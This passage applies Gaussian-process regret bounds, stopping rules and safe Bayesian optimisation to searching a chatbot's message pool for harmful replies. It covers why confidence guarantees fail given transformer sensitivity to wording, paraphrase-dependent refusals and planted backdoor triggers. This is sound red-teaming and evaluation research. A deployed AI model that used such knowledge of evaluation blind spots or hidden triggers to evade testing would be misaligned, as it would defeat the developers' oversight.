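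A search that clears only part of the pool is still useful to the developer. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) describes the general task, which is to classify every input as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The standard method classifies an input as above the threshold if its whole band lies above, and as below if its whole band lies below. If 3,000 messages remain undetermined after a search of the chatbot's pool, the developer can run those 3,000 instead of all 100,000.

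The guarantee for such a sorting has to hold for all inputs together. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) shows that a search can classify any given input to within a chosen accuracy once $T/\gamma_T$ is large enough, but the stated probability applies to each input separately. With a band of two standard deviations, that probability is about 95%, so in a pool of 100,000 messages, about 4,600 true scores would lie outside their bands on average. A claim that the pool contains no failures needs the much wider band of the GP-UCB theorem, which covers all messages at once.

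### Deciding when to stop

Most searches run until the budget is gone. A stopping rule ends the search earlier, once the best input found is probably close to the maximum under the model. Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, proposed a rule that estimates this probability by simulation. At each step, the computer draws many score functions consistent with the results so far, finds the peak of each, and counts how often the score of the best input found is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of that peak. The search stops when the proportion is high enough. Part of the allowed error probability $\delta$ covers the chance that the estimate is off because the computer drew a limited number of functions.

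A tester looking for failures could adapt this rule by counting how many simulated functions reach 0.8 anywhere in the pool. If almost none do, a missed failure is unlikely under the model. This check is often less demanding than the confidence band, which allows for an error at every input separately, even though errors at similar inputs tend to occur together.

Wilson tested the rule with a target success rate of 95%. On random functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, between 96% and 100% of runs ended within the tolerance. On four-dimensional functions whose kernel settings the software had to estimate from the data, the rate fell to 88% and 92% at two noise levels. The rule did worst on a standard six-dimensional test function with a minimum of −3.32. In a third of the runs, the fitted model was smoother than the true function, and the search ended at a different local minimum,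 at −3.20. These runs would have counted as successes with a slightly larger tolerance. But a model that is too smooth also tends to miss narrow failure regions, and its output doesn't show the tester that it has missed them.

Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, built a stopping rule from the GP-UCB proof instead. The width of the band at the tested input limits the shortfall of that test, so the search can stop when this width, with a small correction, falls below $\varepsilon$. They also tightened the limit by about 30%. In six dimensions, with the correct kernel settings and a budget of 512 tests, all runs succeeded, but they stopped only after an average of 483 tests at one noise level and 510 at another. The runs had found an input within the tolerance after about 10 and 12 tests, and used the remaining tests to prove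 that nothing much better existed. Wilson's rule stopped after about 14 and 16 tests on the same problems, with success rates of 96% and 92%.

When the software had to estimate the kernel settings, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 72% and 60% for their rule and 20% and 18% for Wilson's. The target was still 95%. The functions were still random draws from a Gaussian process, so only the right settings were unknown, and a tester knows less than that about a real system.

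The developer can run fewer tests by deciding in advance when to check the band. The multiplier of 7.4 allows for a check after every test. If the developer checks only once, at a time fixed beforehand, a multiplier of 5.4 is enough for the chatbot's pool, provided the scores are a random draw from the Gaussian process.

The choice of tests matters too, because finding a high score and showing that no higher one exists are different tasks. Wilson suspects that the acquisition rule in those experiments was better at finding high scores. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, study a search that only explores, without trying to make each test score high. They prove that its simple regret is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$, ignoring logarithms, which is the best possible order in the cases where a lower bound is known. A tester who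 wants to show that a domain contains no failures loses nothing by sending messages that draw harmless replies.

### The effect of dimension

For the squared exponential kernel, Srinivas and colleagues bounded the information gain by a multiple of $(\ln T)^{d+1}$. Leaving out constants and the confidence multiplier, the guaranteed gap after $T$ tests is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{(\ln T)^{d+1}}{T}}.$$

The table gives its value after one million tests and the value from the sharper rate, which divides the information gain by $(\ln \ln T)^d$.

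| Dimensions | Original rate | Sharper rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 15 |
| 20 | 940 million | 60,000 |

In two dimensions, a gap of 0.05 would be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. In 20 dimensions, the original formula gives almost a billion, which cannot be the regret of any real search. Information gain never grows faster than the number of tests. In the earlier example of unrelated inputs, it was about 2.3 per test, the maximum at that noise level, and the square root of 2.3 is about 1.5. A figure in the table much larger than 1.5 means that the formula has exceeded this ceiling. Even at the ceiling, the bound is only as good as the band before any testing. For the chatbot, with a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and a multiplier of 7.4, that band is almost 3 wide. The bound is therefore vacuous, because the developer already knew that no two scores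 differ by more than 1.

More tests do eventually help. In 20 dimensions, the sharper formula falls to 0.1 after about $3 \times 10^{27}$ tests.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the problem

Researchers have proved limits that apply to every algorithm, however good. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, gave the first such limits for noisy scores and a bounded norm. They divide the domain into a grid of $M$ small cells and build one score function per cell, nearly flat except for a smooth bump of height $2\varepsilon$ in that cell. Any input scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum for at most one of these functions, so an algorithm that finds a nearly worst input has also identified the cell with the bump.

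When any algorithm runs on a completely flat function, its $T$ tests are spread over $M$ cells, so at least one cell receives no more than $T/M$ of them on average. If we place the bump in that cell and run the algorithm again, tests in other cells give almost the same results as before. Tests inside the cell score up to $2\varepsilon$ higher, but detecting a difference of that size takes about $s^2/\varepsilon^2$ tests, where $s^2$ is the noise variance. With too few tests in the cell, the algorithm behaves much as it did on the flat function and will probably miss the bump. Choosing tests based on earlier results does not help, because those results contain almost no information about where the bump is.

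To find the bump wherever it is, an algorithm needs on the order of $M s^2/\varepsilon^2$ tests. The limit $B$ on the norm determines how many cells there can be, since a narrower bump of the same height is rougher and has a larger norm. Leaving out constants, Scarlett and colleagues obtain

$$M \approx \left(\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/\nu} \text{(Matérn)}, \qquad M \approx \left(\log\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2} \text{(squared exponential)}.$$

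With $B = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 2.5$, this gives about 100 cells in five dimensions and 100 million in 20.

For the chatbot, the flat function might be a score of 0.6 on nearly every message, and the bump might be a small cluster of messages that score 0.8. Five hundred tests that all score near 0.6 are consistent with a pool that has no failures, but also with many pools that contain such a cluster.

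For the squared exponential kernel, the exponent of $d/2$ left open whether the upper bounds were too pessimistic about dimension. *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* nearly closes this gap for inputs on the surface of a sphere, which is where sentence embeddings lie once a tester has scaled them to equal length. There, every algorithm needs at least on the order of

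$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\right)^{d}$$

tests, close to the number that the best known algorithms need.

These limits concern the hardest functions within the norm bound. *Instance-Dependent Regret Analysis of Kernelized Bandits* (2022) points out that they may be too pessimistic for the particular function a tester faces, and derives limits that depend on that function. This is a good reason to expect searches to find failures faster than the worst case suggests, but it is less help in showing that no failure exists. The tester does not know whether the system's score function is easy, because a function with a hidden bump looks easy until a test lands on the bump.

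### Domains too large to explore

Some guarantees do hold when the search can cover only a tiny part of the domain. Wüthrich, Schölkopf and Krause (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains*, compare the highest score that a search finds on average with the highest score that exists on average. They assume noiseless scores drawn from a known Gaussian process with a mean of zero, and they slightly modify the usual acquisition rules so that the search looks for low scores as well as high ones. For a domain of $N$ inputs, the ratio of the two averages is at least roughly

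$$\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{\log N}}$$

when both numbers are very large. At realistic sizes the exact bound is lower. With $10^{20}$ inputs and a million tests, the search can expect to reach about 40% of the expected maximum after testing one input in $10^{14}$. This holds for every kernel, even one that treats all inputs as unrelated. In that case the formula is also the best any algorithm can do, because each test is just another independent draw.

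The search must know the kernel to achieve this. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that every method that ignores the kernel reaches at most a fraction $T/N$ of the expected maximum on some problem. Their example is a function that is zero everywhere except at one input, which the method has no way to locate.

For the chatbot's pool and 500 tests, the exact bound is about 38%. This percentage applies to scores measured from the prior mean of 0.3, so if the expected maximum is 0.8, the expected highest score found is at least about 0.49. This gives some assurance that the search will find a fairly bad reply, but 0.49 is well below the failure threshold, and the bound describes an average over many random score functions. A developer who finds 0.49 in one search therefore cannot conclude that the maximum is 0.8 or less. Wüthrich and colleagues write that their results have "little direct practical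 relevance" and are meant to help researchers understand the problem.

### What a tight bound leaves out

Suppose none of these difficulties arose and the developer knew the maximum exactly. If it is below 0.8, the pool contains no failures. If it is 0.95, the developer knows that at least one message fails, but not how many do. The maximum is the same whether one message in the pool scores 0.95 or 30,000 do, and a search that finds any of them has zero simple regret. Ghosh and colleagues propose future work on finding the regions where a system fails. Part-X, covered later, estimates the size of such regions.

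The maximum also does not show how often users send the failing messages. A message that scores 0.95 might be a question that thousands of people ask every day, or a string of odd characters that nobody will type. The regret is the same in both cases because its definition does not include a probability distribution over inputs.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the search domain. Even if all 100,000 messages in the pool are safe, users will write others that may not be. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) deals with a related problem for machines that engineers test in a simulator. It first finds the worst case in the simulator, then uses a separate limit on how far the real machine's behaviour can differ from the simulated behaviour. Together they give a limit on the real machine's worst case that holds with at least a stated probability.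 The paper applies the method to a Segway. The chatbot's developer would need a similar limit on how much the severity score can differ between a user's message and the nearest message in the pool.

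## Whether a language model's behaviour is smooth enough

The regret bounds already assume a limit on how much the severity score can differ between neighbouring messages inside the pool. The kernel and the norm set that limit. If the score $f$ has an RKHS norm of at most $B$, and the tester scales the kernel so that $k(x,x) = 1$, then any two messages satisfy

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le B\sqrt{2 - 2k(x,x')}.$$

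With $B = 1$, two messages with a kernel value of 0.99 can differ by at most 0.14 in score, and two with a kernel value of 0.9 by at most 0.45. For unrelated messages the limit is 1.41, which does not restrict scores that range from 0 to 1.

For the squared exponential kernel, the inequality implies

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \frac{B}{\ell}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ now stand for the messages' embeddings and $\ell$ is the length scale. Mathematicians call a function with a limit of this form Lipschitz continuous, and the smallest factor that works is its Lipschitz constant. So a score that meets the theorem's assumptions must be Lipschitz continuous in the tester's embedding. The kernel demands more than that (it also rules out kinks, for example), but this is a part of the assumption that researchers have studied in detail for language models.

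### Guiding a search is easier than bounding a score

A kernel can guide a search well and still give a wrong confidence band. Sentence embeddings made the search on BlenderBot-3B far more successful than random choice, so they contained information about where failures were. A search benefits whenever failures tend to have failing neighbours, but the band has to contain the true score of every message, including failures whose neighbours are all harmless.

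Imagine that 1,000 messages in the chatbot's pool fail. Of these, 900 are in groups of similar messages and 100 are isolated, each next to a harmless near-paraphrase. A search would soon find the groups, and its success rate would be much the same without the other 100.

Suppose one of the isolated failures has a true score of 0.9 and its neighbour has scored 0.1 in a test. With a correlation of 0.99 and the prior used earlier (a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2), the model predicts 0.10 for the failure, with a standard deviation of 0.028. Even the wide GP-UCB band, which extends 7.4 standard deviations above the prediction, reaches only 0.31, while the true score is 28 standard deviations above it. The search will also test this message late, because its upper limit is low.

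The developer can check the band by running randomly chosen messages and counting how many scores fall outside it. If 500 such checks find none, the share of messages with scores outside the band is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. In a pool of 100,000 messages, almost 600 could still have scores outside the band.

### Smoothness inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and mixes these vectors in layers called self-attention. Each output of a layer is a weighted average of the linearly transformed token vectors, with weights that depend on dot products between the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

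Their proof is easiest to follow when each of the $N$ tokens is a single number. The output for token $i$ is then

$$f_i = \sum_{j} P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

where $a$ is a learned weight. At $x_i = 0$ all tokens get equal weight, so the output is their plain average. As $x_i$ moves away from 0, the output changes at a rate of $a$ times the variance of the tokens, plus $1/N$. Take the tokens 0, 10 and −10, with $a = 1$. The output for the first token is 0. Moving that token to 0.1 raises its output to about 5.8, because two thirds of the weight shifts to the token at 10. Spreading the other tokens further apart makes the change steeper, without any upper limit.

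A limit exists once the token vectors have a maximum length, and real transformers do restrict it, with normalisation layers that rescale the vectors. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for $n$ tokens with vectors of length at most $R$, the Lipschitz constant of one self-attention unit is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\lVert V\rVert \sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n},$$

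where $V$ and $A$ are matrices of learned weights. Four times as many tokens roughly double this limit, and doubling the length of the vectors can quadruple it. A similar bound holds for the masked version used in text generators, where each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

Castin and colleagues also measured the steepness of layers in BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers, on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. The steepness grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so the layers were about twice as steep on a passage 16 times as long. On inputs built to be steep, it grew at the worst-case rate of $\sqrt{n}$. These inputs were vectors fed straight into the layer, and there may be no text that produces them. In the trained GPT-2, the growth could be faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because longer passages came with larger vectors.

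*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews later work, including a 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues that depends on the input's attention weights. One factor in that bound is largest when a token splits its attention equally between two others, and zero when every token attends to only one. The guaranteed smoothness therefore varies from prompt to prompt. The review also describes a problem with the standard normalisation layer, which divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries and so becomes arbitrarily steep as that standard deviation approaches zero.

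Multiplying the limits of a network's successive steps gives a limit for the whole network. GPT-2 has 12 attention layers, each followed by a feed-forward layer. Each of these 24 steps adds its output to its input, so a step with limit $L$ contributes a factor of $1 + L$. Even if $L$ were only 1 at every step, the product would be $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1.

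This figure is a product that assumes every layer is at its steepest at once, so it doesn't show that the network is rough. Luo and colleagues describe bounds of this type as typically loose, and they call constraining a transformer's Lipschitz constant an open problem.

### From the network to the judged score

Even a proof that a whole transformer has a small Lipschitz constant would not be enough. It would limit how fast the next-token probabilities change as the token vectors change, but several more steps connect a user's message to the token vectors and the probabilities to the severity score.

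Text changes in jumps. A typo can split a word into different tokens, which moves the network's input a long way while the tester's sentence embedding hardly changes. Luo and colleagues note that the usual Lipschitz constant does not directly apply to text. They describe an alternative based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Researchers have trained text classifiers with a guaranteed limit on this version of the constant, but these were convolutional networks, which have a different architecture from chatbots.

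The way a chatbot chooses words can also make the severity score jump. With randomness switched off, it always picks the most probable next token. Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 0.501 as the first word of the reply and "Sure" has 0.499, so the chatbot starts with "Sorry". A tiny change to the message can reverse the order, and the score may rise from 0.05 to 0.9. If the tester instead averages the score over many sampled replies, the same change moves the average by only about 0.002.

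Averaging does not solve the problem for long replies, because small changes at each token can add up. If an edit to the message shifts at most 0.5% of the probability at each of 200 tokens, the general limit on the change in the average score is 200 × 0.005 = 1, which is the full range of the score.

The grader, which comes last, is often a language model with its own sensitivity to wording, and many graders return a verdict or a whole number. If a pass scores 0 and a failure scores 1, two almost identical messages on either side of the boundary have scores that differ by 1. On a continuous domain, a score with such a jump has no finite norm under the usual kernels. The developer of the example chatbot avoids this particular difficulty by searching on the graded score and applying the threshold of 0.8 only afterwards.

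### Measured sensitivity to wording

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt could shift a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. The questions stayed the same, so at least 30% of the answers must have switched between right and wrong. The true share may be higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

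*Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested. GPT-5 in its minimal thinking mode had the largest absolute declines, despite its high accuracy on the original questions. These surface edits had a larger effect than the other changes in the study. This is a problem for a kernel built on sentence embeddings, because a stray space hardly changes a prompt's meaning and the kernel would probably score the two versions as very similar.

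Older models could be far more sensitive. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart, and the worst scored only 9.4%. Current models may behave better, so a tester should measure the system at hand rather than rely on these figures. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that the worst prompts are often unpredictable. A band can allow for large differences where its underlying model predicts them, but it fails if they occur elsewhere.

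These experiments scored correctness. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) is closer to the chatbot's problem. It introduces 10,000 prompts, grouped into paraphrases with the same intent, and compares each rejected prompt with its nearest accepted neighbours. Models sometimes accepted one phrasing and refused a close paraphrase. The prompts were harmless, so the refusals were mistakes, and the results don't measure how often rewording gets a harmful request accepted. But if models are similarly inconsistent about harmful requests, severity scores will change sharply between paraphrases of those requests.

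A kernel can still be useful for search, because most paraphrases may get similar scores. But the guarantee requires the limit to hold for all of them.

The extreme case is a planted trigger, where someone trains a model to behave normally unless a message contains a rare code word. Two messages that differ only in that word may have nearly the same embedding and opposite scores. A proof in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) uses a mathematical version of this, in which the score is zero everywhere on a continuous domain except at a single point that no algorithm has any chance of hitting.

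### Kernels that assume equal roughness everywhere

The squared exponential and Matérn kernels are both stationary, meaning that the kernel value depends only on the difference between two inputs, $k(x,x') = \mathcal{K}(x - x')$, and not on where they are. Two messages about football get the same kernel value as two messages about medicine that are the same distance apart.

A chatbot's severity score is probably rougher in some regions than in others. It may be close to zero for every message about football, however the user words it, and then change abruptly where the chatbot switches between refusing and helping. The statistical model uses the same length scale for both regions. If it is long, the model extrapolates harmless scores across the refusal boundary, and its uncertainty band is too narrow there. If it is short, the search has to test football messages as densely as dangerous ones.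 Covering a ten-dimensional domain equally well with half the length scale takes about 1,000 times as many tests.

Software that estimates the length scale from the results can make the problem worse. If most of the tested messages lie in flat regions, a long length scale fits them well, and the few results near the boundary have little influence on the estimate.

The roughness can also depend on which part of the prompt changes. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) modified prompts for 11 models in seven ways. Within the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, smaller models were more sensitive to changes in the second half of the prompt, and larger models to changes in the first half. A kernel that suits one model may therefore be wrong for a larger model in the same family.

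A tester can use a kernel with a different length scale in each region, but has to know in advance roughly where the boundaries lie. The ProEval kernel based on other models' results does not use distances between texts, but it predicts weaknesses poorly when only the new model has them.

### When the score is only approximately smooth

The assumption might be nearly true. Bogunovic and Krause study a score $f^*$ that lies within $\varepsilon$ of some function $f$ with a norm of at most $B$, at every input:

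$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |f^*(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The misspecification $\varepsilon$ is a limit on how far the true score can be from a smooth function $f$. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the standard confidence band is no longer guaranteed to be valid. A tester who knows $\varepsilon$ can restore a valid band for $f$ by adding $\varepsilon\sqrt{t}/s$ to the band's multiplier after $t$ tests, where $s^2$ is the noise variance used in the model. The true score can still lie up to $\varepsilon$ outside this band.

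The extra term grows because errors at many tested inputs can shift a prediction in the same direction. If the developer tests one message $t$ times, the uncertainty at that message falls to about $s/\sqrt{t}$, so the extra width there is $(\varepsilon\sqrt{t}/s)(s/\sqrt{t}) = \varepsilon$. This width comes from misspecification, so it remains even after repeated tests have averaged out the noise.

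With this wider band, the cumulative regret is at most of order

$$B\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + \sqrt{(\ln(1/\delta) + \gamma_T)\,\gamma_T T} + \varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}.$$

The first two terms are the familiar ones. Dividing the third by $T$ leaves $\varepsilon\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, which grows as the search goes on. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an information gain of 10 and $s = 1$, the constants in the proof give an average penalty of about 0.55. An error of 0.05 per message can thus produce a penalty larger than the gap between a typical score of 0.3 and the failure threshold.

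Bogunovic and Krause also give an algorithm that does not need to know $\varepsilon$. In each phase, it tests the most uncertain inputs and then discards any whose scores look too low to be the maximum. Its regret bound is of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. Because its band may be wrong, it can discard the true worst input, but the proof shows that an input with a fairly close score always remains. A tester still needs to know $\varepsilon$ to calculate the bound.

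Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, reduce the penalty. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their regret bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + \varepsilon T.$$

Ignoring constants, the average penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when the information gain is 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The algorithm fits a separate model in each region of the domain, so errors in one region cannot distort predictions in another. It splits a region once that region contains enough tests.

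The improvement requires a stationary kernel whose complexity falls fast enough as the search narrows to a small region, which is true of Matérn kernels. The algorithm also needs $B$ and $\varepsilon$ as inputs. Each split halves a region along every dimension, so in 20 dimensions a single split creates about a million new regions. The first term also remains a problem, because for a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 2.5$ in 20 dimensions it allows an average gap of about 0.4 after 10,000 tests, again ignoring constants.

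No algorithm can remove the $\varepsilon T$ term in general, as the score with a single hidden point shows. If the point has height $\varepsilon$, the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the zero function, which is perfectly smooth, but every test that misses the point falls short of the maximum by $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the average gap therefore never falls below about $\varepsilon$.

For a chatbot, $\varepsilon$ may not be small, because it is the largest error over all messages. Suppose two paraphrases with a kernel value of 0.99 score 0.9 and 0.1. With $B = 1$, any function that meets the assumption can differ by at most 0.14 between them, so it must be wrong by at least 0.33 on one of them. $\varepsilon$ is therefore at least 0.33, even if the model is accurate for the rest of the pool. With an unavoidable gap of that size, the developer could not clear the pool unless the highest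 score found was below 0.47.

### Any score on a finite pool has a finite norm

There is a good reply to much of this. The chatbot's pool is finite, and on a finite set of distinct inputs the assumption can always be made true. The squared exponential and Matérn kernels are strictly positive definite, which means that the table $K$ of kernel values between distinct inputs always has an inverse. For any list of scores $y$, however erratic, there is then a function that matches all of them exactly, and the smallest norm of such a function is

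$$\sqrt{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}.$$

Refusal boundaries, typos and even planted triggers fit, as long as the embedding gives each message a different vector. Bogunovic and Krause similarly note that on continuous domains, some kernels, known as universal, can approximate every continuous score as closely as desired if $B$ is large enough.

Jumps in a language model's scores therefore don't put them outside the scope of the theorems, because on a finite pool the misspecification is zero for a large enough $B$. For the two paraphrases above, the misspecification is at least 0.33 with $B = 1$ and at least 0.19 with $B = 3$, and with $B$ at about 5.7 a function can match both scores exactly. But the confidence band widens as $B$ grows, and the developer has to choose $B$ before seeing the scores that determine how large it must be.

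## Whether anyone can know the norm bound

The theorems give no method for choosing $B$. Papers on the theory usually treat it as given. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known bound and cites six earlier works that do the same. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the tester knows the norm itself.

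The choice matters because $B$ sets the width of the confidence band. For noiseless scores, with the kernel scaled as before and a prediction of zero before testing, the band is

$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \sigma_t(x)\sqrt{B^2 - \lVert\mu_t\rVert^2} \le B\,\sigma_t(x),$$

where $\lVert\mu_t\rVert$ is the norm of the model's own prediction, which a computer can calculate from the results.

The isolated failure from the previous section has a true score of 0.9, while a near-paraphrase of it scored 0.1. With a kernel value of 0.99 between them and $B = 1$, the band for the failure ends at 0.24, so the developer would wrongly clear it. The band reaches the true score only if $B$ is at least 5.7.

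A large $B$ avoids this mistake, but then each test clears very few other messages. To clear a message with a predicted score of 0.3, the developer needs an uncertainty below $0.5/B$. With $B = 1$, one test is enough if the tested message has a kernel value of 0.87 with the one being cleared. With $B = 10$ the kernel value has to be about 0.9988, and with $B = 100$ it has to be about 0.99999, so the developer can clear almost no messages without running them.

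### What two messages reveal about B

Two scores are enough to show that a chosen $B$ is too small. An RKHS has an inner product, which turns two functions into a number, and $f(x) = \langle f, k(\cdot,x)\rangle$ for every input $x$. Subtracting this equation for two inputs and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|f(x) - f(y)| = |\langle f,\, k(\cdot,x) - k(\cdot,y)\rangle| \le \lVert f\rVert\,\lVert k(\cdot,x) - k(\cdot,y)\rVert.$$

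The square of the last factor is $k(x,x) + k(y,y) - 2k(x,y)$, which equals $2 - 2k(x,y)$ when $k(x,x) = 1$ for every input. Since $\lVert f\rVert \le B$, this gives the limit on neighbouring scores used earlier:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le B\sqrt{2 - 2k(x,y)}.$$

If two prompts have a kernel value of 0.99 and score 0 and 1, then $B$ must be at least $1/\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 7.1. If their kernel value is 0.9999, the minimum rises to about 71. A stray space or typo that flips the chatbot's answer could easily produce such a pair.

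The true norm can be much larger than the minimum calculated from any single pair, because the squares of the norms add up across unrelated parts of the pool. Suppose the pool's 100 isolated failures are all like the one above and unrelated to each other. Each pair on its own requires a $B$ of 5.7, but together they require $\sqrt{100} \times 5.7$, or about 57.

Test results can therefore refute a chosen $B$ but cannot confirm it. If 500 scores all fit a function with a norm of 2, the true norm may still be 57, because the steep pairs may be among the untested messages. To calculate the norm exactly, the developer would need the scores of all 100,000 messages, which would make the bound unnecessary.

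On a finite pool, the developer can prove one value of $B$ without running any tests. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so some function with a norm of at most $\sqrt{n/\lambda_{\min}}$ fits them, where $n$ is the number of messages and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of kernel values. But if the two most similar messages have a kernel value of 0.9999, this bound is at least 32,000. To clear an untested message with a predicted score of 0.3, the developer would then need a tested message whose kernel value with it is within about one part in eight billion of 1.

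### Evidence from safe Bayesian optimisation

Engineers who tune robots and medical devices have the same problem, and for them a wrong $B$ can break a machine or harm a patient. Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings without trying any whose performance falls below a safety threshold. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a few settings the engineer knows are safe and uses the confidence band to infer which others are safe. The chatbot's developer makes the same inference when clearing messages, so a wrong band can lead SafeOpt to try an unsafe setting and the developer to clear a failing message.

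Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has replaced the theoretical multiplier on the uncertainty with a rule of thumb, typically a fixed value of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. The habit extends beyond safe optimisation. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), engineers now mostly use a fixed multiplier, and the theoretical one can make a search explore too much.

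To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random one-dimensional functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. With a multiplier of 2, the true function left the band at one or more points in 27% of the data sets on average, and the rate varied widely between functions.

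They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. The versions with a stated $B$ used a theoretically valid formula for the width and an allowed failure probability of 1%.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| $B = 2.5$ (too small) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| $B = 10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30% |
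| $B = 20$ (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68% |

With $B = 2.5$, the average was still below 1%, but the rate on one function was more than 13 times the 1% maximum that the theorem guarantees for every function within the norm bound. An engineer who tried only a handful of functions might therefore think this value was fine. With $B = 20$, only twice the true value, the band was so wide that most runs could not find any new setting to try. Even with a correct $B$, unsafe runs reappeared when the kernel's length scale was four times too long.

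Fiedler and colleagues also reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm. For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that heavily penalizes rapid oscillation, which helps with intuition. But they know of no way, in any non-trivial case, to turn what an engineer realistically knows about a system into a number for $B$. Choosing a very large value doesn't solve this, since nobody knows how large is large enough.

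### Limiting the slope instead

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, does not need $B$ to stay safe. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant $L$ and a known limit $E$ on the size of the measurement error. Applied to the chatbot, it would clear a message $x$ if some tested message $x_t$ with a measured score of $y_t$ satisfies

$$y_t + E + L\,d(x_t, x) < 0.8,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two embeddings. The Gaussian process still chooses the tests, but a bad kernel can no longer cause a wrong verdict. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the verdict is certain. In the experiments above, this method had no unsafe runs, and only 0.02% of its runs failed to start. It also found better settings on average than any version of SafeOpt in the table.

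The Lipschitz constant has another advantage for a pool of messages, because it depends only on the steepest pair. If embeddings have length 1 and the kernel value is their dot product, the 100 isolated failures that raised $B$ to 57 require an $L$ of only 5.7. A test with a score of 0.3 then clears every message whose dot product with the tested message is above about 0.996, whereas with $B = 57$ the dot product has to be above 0.9999.

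But the tester still has to know $L$. Fiedler and colleagues calculated it by evaluating each function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which requires access to the whole function. An engineer may know from physics how sensitive a machine is to a setting, but nobody knows in a comparable way how sensitive a chatbot's severity score is to wording. The proven bounds for transformers are far too loose to help.

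As with $B$, two messages can refute a value of $L$, but only testing the whole pool can confirm one. The developer could use the largest slope that scores between 0 and 1 allow, which is 1 divided by the smallest distance between any two messages. But then no test would clear any other message, because even a score of 0 clears only messages closer than 0.8 times that smallest distance.

### Estimating the norm from test results

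Several researchers have tried to estimate the norm during the search, starting from the smallest norm that fits the results so far. This number never exceeds the true norm and rises towards it as tests fill the domain. Deriving an upper limit from it requires an extra assumption.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate the true norm from this rising number and from how densely the tests cover the domain. To check the estimate, it draws random functions that agree with the measured scores up to noise, and averages their norms. The estimate must exceed that average by a margin that allows for chance. On toy functions with a true norm of 1, the estimate had to be at least 5.71 after five tests, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

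The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of such random functions. That average depends on how rough the engineer allows the random functions to be, so the engineer has to choose a roughness setting instead of the $B$ that SafeOpt needs. The paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail if the true function is very rough and there are few tests. The experiments used one-dimensional functions and a real pendulum with two controller settings.

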